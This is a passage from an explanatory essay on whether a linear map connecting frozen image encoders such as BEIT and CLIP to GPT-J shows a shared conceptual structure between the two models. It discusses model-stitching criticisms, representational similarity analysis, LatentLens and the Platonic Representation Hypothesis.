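BEIT scored only 0.04 higher than an animal picked at random, which scores 0.76 on average. Random picks score this high because all 50 animals are mammals, so any two of them share a category quite far down the hierarchy. If c is 10 steps down and both animals are 13 steps down, they score 20/26, or 0.77, however different they look. For humpback whales, BEIT scored 0.66, lower than the 0.73 for a random pick. Some of the "mistakes" may also have been correct but less specific, such as "bear" for a polar bear.

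The random encoder scored 0.64, presumably because many of its captions mentioned no animal. BEIT's score is good evidence that GPT-J received the information that the picture contained an animal, but weak evidence that it received much information about which kind.

The dataset also lists 85 properties, such as "stripes" and "claws", which give better evidence. The researchers averaged the properties of the animals that GPT-J named and measured how well this average identified the properties of the animal in the photograph. BEIT scored 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for animals picked at random and 0.74 for the random encoder.

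Those averages include captions that named the right animal, so the animals that BEIT's captions rarely or never named are the most informative. Only 4% of captions named the rhinoceros, but BEIT's property score for it was 0.81, against 0.48 for random picks. Walruses scored 0.70 against 0.39, although no caption named one. But BEIT did slightly worse than random picks on chimpanzees and clearly worse on German shepherds. BEIT may convey that an animal is large or lives in water more reliably than it conveys finer differences.

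Results for ordinary COCO photographs support the same conclusion, with a much lower baseline of about 0.4, the Wu-Palmer similarity score for random words. BEIT's captions used the exact noun less often than the other encoders' captions, but scored about as high or higher on similarity in four of five groups of nouns. For example, when the photograph showed a bus, GPT-J often named another vehicle.

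GPT-J may also add details that the image prompt doesn't convey. If the prompt conveys a beach, GPT-J might add that someone is building a sandcastle, because the two often occur together in text. Merullo and colleagues call this "LM runoff" and think its effect is limited. The random encoders show that guesses made without a correct clue score very low, but they don't show how much GPT-J can add once it has one. In the animal results too, a picture with a lot of sea might lead GPT-J to write "dolphin" when the animal is a walrus, even if the image prompt contained nothing about the animal's body.

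It is also possible that BEIT distinguishes the animals but W loses the distinction. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes to recognise objects from each encoder's vectors. On COCO, BEIT did somewhat worse than NF-ResNet50 and CLIP but far better than a random encoder. On a dataset of tiny, blurry images, it beat NF-ResNet50 by 0.57 to 0.47. BEIT's vectors may contain more information about categories than its 13% on the animals suggests. A probe has the advantage of learning from labels for exactly the categories in the test, whereas W learns from whatever the captions mention.

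### Do category labels count as language?

CLIP, which had the most linguistic supervision in training, did best, followed by NF-ResNet50 and then BEIT, which had the least. But the three encoders also differ in architecture, training images and the length of the image prompts they produce, and any of these differences could have affected the ranking.

The comparison between two versions of BEIT is much better controlled. Both learned to predict hidden patches, and one then learned to classify images from the same dataset. They have the same architecture and prompt length. Classification training raised the COCO score from 22.3 to 51.0. On NoCaps, a caption test that includes objects missing from COCO, the score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. The second version had more training overall, but more training on patch prediction seems unlikely to have doubled the score.

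It is less clear that this is an effect of language. Classification training represents each category as a number, so changing or removing the category names would not affect the training. BEIT therefore never learned the word "squirrel" or how people use it. But the categories follow English nouns, so the encoder learns to separate squirrels from rabbits even when they look alike, and to group squirrels together even when they look different. Merullo and colleagues call this indirect access to linguistic supervision.

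A simpler explanation fits the result equally well: an encoder needs a training signal to separate things that look alike, and any signal that distinguishes the same categories would work. Labels that group things differently from nouns, such as an animal's habitat, could help decide between the two explanations, but the study did not include any.

Later work suggests that image encoders trained without captions or labels can be useful to language models. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on two billion web images, and CLIP encoders on the same images with captions. They connected each encoder to a language model and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about images. With 5 billion or more parameters, the image-only encoders could exceed the CLIP encoders' average score. However, the connection was nonlinear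 and the language model also changed during training, so the result doesn't show that a linear map would be enough.

Training without captions can still expose an encoder to language, because photographs contain signs, labels and documents. When Fan and colleagues trained an encoder on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score for reading text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's 36.1.

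Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found that exposure to writing in images can teach an encoder something about word meaning. They printed words onto photographs and compared the vectors that different models produced. In the two largest DINOv3 models, which were trained only on images, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other words. Older image-only models scored close to zero. BEIT probably had much less exposure to writing, since it was trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly focus on objects.

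### Similar connectors in later systems

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a very similar design for LLaVA, an assistant that can discuss images. LLaVA connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna through a single matrix. The first stage of training, which is almost the LiMBeR procedure, updates only the matrix, using 595,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The second stage trains both the matrix and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images.

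The second stage may not always need to change the language model. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, tuning only LLaVA's matrix was enough for demonstrations of chat about images, though it took longer. Some other systems keep both models frozen. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes one with linear maps from images to the language model and from text to the image encoder's space. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) follows LiMBeR's captioning method but adds a second training objective, which pushes the image and text representations to contain the same information.

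A linear map is not always the best connector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that replacing LLaVA's linear map with a small two-layer network improved results. Eichenberg and colleagues found no improvement from two nonlinear connectors in MAGMA, but they also trained the encoder and adapters, which could have made up for a simple connector.

Training the connector first, with both models frozen, is still common. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes it as the first of two training stages in most such systems. Yang, Tang and colleagues trained 210 systems this way in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), pairing 70 encoders with three language models. They then trained the language models too, as LLaVA's developers did, so the final scores do not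 show how alike the encoders and language models were beforehand.

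## What does the success of a linear map show about the two kinds of model?

Merullo and colleagues take LiMBeR's success as evidence that text models and image models organise concepts in similar ways. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both models were frozen, so only the linear map could adapt one to the other.
2. A linear map can do very little translating by itself.
3. GPT-J still described images that reached it through the map.
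4. So the two models must already have represented concepts in similar ways.

They add that the extent of the similarity is not well understood, and that the image vectors seem to differ in ways the language model's space cannot capture.

However, the success of a linear map shows that two models are alike only if a map would fail between models that were different. That doesn't follow from the claim that a linear map should be able to connect models that are alike.

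### How much can a linear map do?

When vectors have only two numbers, a linear map has little freedom, because fixing where two animals go usually fixes where all the others go. CLIP's vectors have 3,072 numbers, which leaves far more room. To see why, imagine an encoder that gives elephants the vector (1, 0, 0), mice (0, 1, 0) and squirrels (0, 0, 1). Multiplying W by one of these vectors picks out one column of W:

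$$W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} = w_1, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = w_2, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = w_3$$

Training can set each column to any values. It could turn w₁ into whatever vector leads GPT-J to write "elephant", and do the same for the other two, even if GPT-J arranged these animals completely differently from the encoder. W would then work like a dictionary with a separate entry for each animal. Each encoder vector has 3,072 numbers, so W has room for up to 3,072 independent entries, and it was trained on three million captions.

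Photographs of elephants differ from one another, so a dictionary like this needs an encoder that groups them tightly and keeps them apart from other animals. When Merullo and colleagues plotted the vectors of the animal photographs in two dimensions, those from CLIP and NF-ResNet50, the two encoders that led to the most correct names, formed a tight cluster for each animal. BEIT's most distinct cluster was of animals that live in water.

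BEIT's mistakes could also occur if the linear map worked like a dictionary. If BEIT gives rhinoceroses and elephants similar vectors, GPT-J may write "elephant" for both, even if its own representations of the two animals are very different. The mistakes are therefore good evidence of which animals BEIT represents similarly, but weak evidence of which ones GPT-J does.

A linear map that works like a dictionary should fail on concepts its training captions never mention. But if the two models share an arrangement of concepts, a map trained on captions that never mention zebras should still send images of zebras to roughly the right place. Merullo and colleagues did not leave any concepts out of the training captions to test this. The NoCaps results don't settle the question either, because Conceptual Captions probably mentions most of the objects in that test.

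GPT-J may also do some of the translating. W only has to produce inputs that GPT-J's billions of parameters can turn into the right words, and those inputs need not be where GPT-J represents the concepts. Captions from the random encoders scored close to zero, which makes this less of a concern. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same kind of control for measuring unwanted learning when researchers join two models. But a random encoder also doesn't group photographs neatly by category, so this control cannot distinguish a shared arrangement from a dictionary.

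### Joining models that represent different things

LiMBeR is a form of model stitching, in which researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. If the combination works about as well as the second network did, they have often concluded that the two networks hold similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that this conclusion can be wrong.

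The researchers trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise ten plain colours. They then joined the colour network to the digit network and trained the connecting layer to match each colour with a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate wherever they joined the two, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on digits. The coloured squares contained no digits, so no information about the shapes of digits could have passed between the networks.

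Next, they replaced the first network with points scattered around ten random vectors, one for each class. This worked too, but accuracy dropped when they spread the points out so that the groups overlapped. They concluded that their joins worked largely because the representations were well clustered. They also joined a network trained on ImageNet photographs to one that recognises birdsong. When they made the join just before the last layer, the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on birdsong.

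LiMBeR is a harder case than these in at least one way, because its image prompts enter GPT-J at the very beginning. With a network trained on ImageNet, the random clusters reached 100% accuracy when they entered at a late layer, but less than 5% at the two earliest places Smith and colleagues tried. They think longer training might have made the early joins work, though, and early joins did work in their simpler digit experiments.

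Captioning also requires more than choosing between ten classes, but GPT-J succeeded mostly at naming objects. On a measure of caption content with a maximum of 100, its captions with CLIP scored 25.1 for objects, 3.8 for attributes such as colour, and 1.8 for relations between objects. MAGMA showed the same pattern. Simply matching each kind of object to its name could account for much of the object score.

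In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the criticism and propose a stricter test. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They then show this artificial image to the second network and train the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's response. If the second network relies on features that the first ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial image and the photograph. The connecting layer then learns the wrong correspondence and does badly on real photographs.

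In this test, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images looked less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The test is hard to apply to LiMBeR because GPT-J can't process images on its own.

### A direct comparison of the two spaces

Merullo and colleagues also compared GPT-J with the image encoders without any map between them. They took COCO photographs of ten kinds of animal, gave the photographs to the encoders and the captions to GPT-J, and used a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). It measures how similar each pair of photographs is according to the encoder, and how similar the corresponding pair of captions is according to GPT-J. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

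$$\text{RSA} = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(\text{sim}(a_i, a_j),\ \text{sim}(b_i, b_j)\big)$$

Here aᵢ is the encoder's vector for photograph i and bᵢ is GPT-J's vector for its caption. If both models place elephants near cows and far from cats, the correlation tends to be high. The correlation between GPT-J and the image encoders was very low.

Merullo and colleagues doubt that RSA captures the relevant kind of similarity, because it also gave BEIT and a random encoder unusually high similarity despite their very different captioning scores. A linear map can also work when the correlation is low. If most of an encoder's numbers described lighting and background, which captions rarely mention, those numbers would dominate the similarities between photographs and lower the correlation. W could still discard them and pass on the rest. The comparison also used GPT-J's last layer, where a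 vector mainly serves to predict the next word. The low correlation therefore neither rules out nor supports a shared arrangement.

### What image vectors resemble inside a language model

Researchers can also examine what image vectors resemble inside the language model. One older method compares them with the vectors of individual words at the model's input. Another, called LogitLens, finds which word the model would predict from each vector. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that both comparisons are unfair because a language model changes a word's vector as it processes the surrounding sentence. The paper instead compares image vectors with the vectors that words have partway through that process.

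They paired three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. In each of the nine pairs, they froze both models and trained only a three-layer nonlinear connector, using captions averaging 167 words.

They then gave each language model about three million short phrases, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", and stored a large sample of the resulting word vectors from eight layers. For each image vector, they found the five most similar stored vectors. GPT-5 received the picture and the five corresponding words, and judged whether any of the words was related to the part of the picture that the image vector represented. Its judgements matched people's in 84% of cases.

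Across these nine pairs and six existing VLMs, GPT-5 judged 68% of the image vectors interpretable on average, versus 32% for the comparison with input words and 24% for LogitLens. In the one pair that the researchers followed during training, the share judged interpretable was about 12% after only 100 steps, so random matches are unlikely to explain the result.

In that pair, OLMo with CLIP, they also varied the training:

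| Change to the training | Image vectors judged interpretable | Words shared with the original top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear map as connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained to say whether an object is at the top or bottom | 38.1% | 0.0 |

The linear map did as well as the nonlinear connector, which gives some support to LiMBeR, though the researchers tested it on only this pair of models. The last row gives less support because it shows that the resemblance between image vectors and relevant words depends partly on training the connector with captions. When the connector learned to report positions instead, with the same encoder and language model, many fewer image vectors resembled relevant words, and the ones that did mostly matched generic words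 such as "upper" and "background".

Surprisingly, image vectors entering the language model were usually most similar to word vectors from its middle layers, such as layer 8 for OLMo with SigLIP and layer 16 for Qwen2 with SigLIP. They then changed little as they passed through the model. Word vectors often had a similarity below 0.4 to their starting point by layer 4, while image vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. The connector seems to produce vectors that are more like those of a word already processed in context than those of a word on its own.

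This is some evidence that the connector does more of the translating than the frozen language model. But the image vectors were often ten to a hundred times longer than the word vectors, which may explain part of the stability. Each layer adds to a vector, and adding the same amount to a much longer vector barely changes its direction.

A model whose image vectors are interpretable doesn't necessarily describe images well. The pairs with DINOv2 had image vectors about as interpretable as those of the pairs with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for the others. GPT-5 counted a vector as interpretable if just one of the five words was related to the picture, even if none of them identified the object. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the nearest words affect what the model writes. Their stored phrases came from descriptions of photographs, which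 may have favoured words for objects.

### How vectors can lie apart and still share structure

In another LUNAR Lab paper, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four VLMs pictures with contradictory captions, such as a dog labelled "A photo of a cat", and asked what was in the picture or what the caption said. The models were usually less accurate than when they had only the picture or only the caption, and most of their wrong answers came from the source they had not been asked about.

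Probes could recover both the animal in the picture and the animal in the caption from the models' internal vectors, so the models had not lost the information. To find out which animal was more prominent, the researchers grouped the vectors with a clustering algorithm and checked whether the groups matched the pictures or the captions. The more closely the groups matched the source the model was asked about, the more often the model answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.94.

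In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers also found an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) that favoured whichever source the question was about. Strengthening its output improved answers about both pictures and captions on most of the datasets. So the same head can select information from either source, though Qwen2.5-VL, unlike GPT-J, was trained on images and text together.

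Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, asked how VLMs keep track of where information came from. They compared image and text vectors at the input to the language model in three VLMs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.21 between vectors of the same kind and 0.02 between an image vector and a text vector. A linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly.

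At first this seems hard to reconcile with a shared arrangement of concepts, but a small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has these vectors:

| | Elephant | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | (10, 0, 3) | (10, 0, 1) |
| Word | (0, 10, 3) | (0, 10, 1) |

The first two numbers depend only on whether the input is a picture or a word, and the third tracks size. A probe can separate pictures from words by checking which of the first two numbers is larger. The picture of an elephant has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the picture of a mouse and only 0.08 with the word "elephant". Yet elephant minus mouse is (0, 0, 2) in both rows. Subtracting each row's average gives (0, 0, 1) for the elephant and (0, 0, −1) for the mouse in both rows.

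Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found something similar in Gemma 3, a VLM from Google. They subtracted a typical word vector from the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter", and subtracted the vector for a plain grey picture from the image vectors. They then adjusted a grey picture until its remaining vector pointed the same way as the concept's. When they used vectors from the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the resulting pictures of animals after being told that they showed an animal. But Gemma's language model had been trained with images, so the result doesn't show that training on text alone would have produced this arrangement.

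The low similarity that Hua and colleagues measured is also compatible with the LatentLens results. Hua and colleagues compared image vectors with words at the input, whereas the image vectors in LatentLens mostly resembled words from the middle layers.

### Are vision and language models converging?

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Their main evidence does not involve stitching. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, and counted how many matched:

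$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here N is the set of nearest neighbours of item i, and k is the number of neighbours, set to 10. A score of 1 means that the nearest neighbours are the same in both models. No map is trained, so a learned translation between the models cannot raise the score. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models tended to score higher.

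In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 examples are too few to test for convergence. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of examples, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

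On a million examples, stronger language models also no longer matched vision models better than weaker ones did. Their advantage returned when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, which suggests that the advantage lies in matching broad categories. Even on the original 1,024 examples, recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests matched vision models less well than the earlier trend predicted.

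On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only until they reached 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, it remained only 51–58% as high as agreement between vision models. It was highest, at 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of variation in each model's vectors, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the others.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend with stronger language models continues when the captions are good. For 21 language models, it compared scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with how well each model's neighbours matched those of the vision model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture, but 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language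 model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clarity and relevance seem to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with how well the neighbours matched.

The same study may help explain why RSA found so little similarity between GPT-J and the image encoders. The models' final layers were never the best match, and about 100 dimensions captured most of the overlap, although the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. Merullo and colleagues had applied RSA to GPT-J's final layer, using all of its dimensions.

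The two 2026 studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The later one used collections of 1,024 examples and ten neighbours, the setting that Koepke and colleagues say detects only broad similarities. It found that vision and language models matched each other much less well than models of the same kind did, with scores a little above 0.3 on the better captions, against about 0.5. Together, the studies are good evidence that separately trained models share broad categories. They are better evidence for this than LiMBeR's captions, which a learned dictionary might partly explain. Neither study found that the models also agree on finer distinctions within a category.
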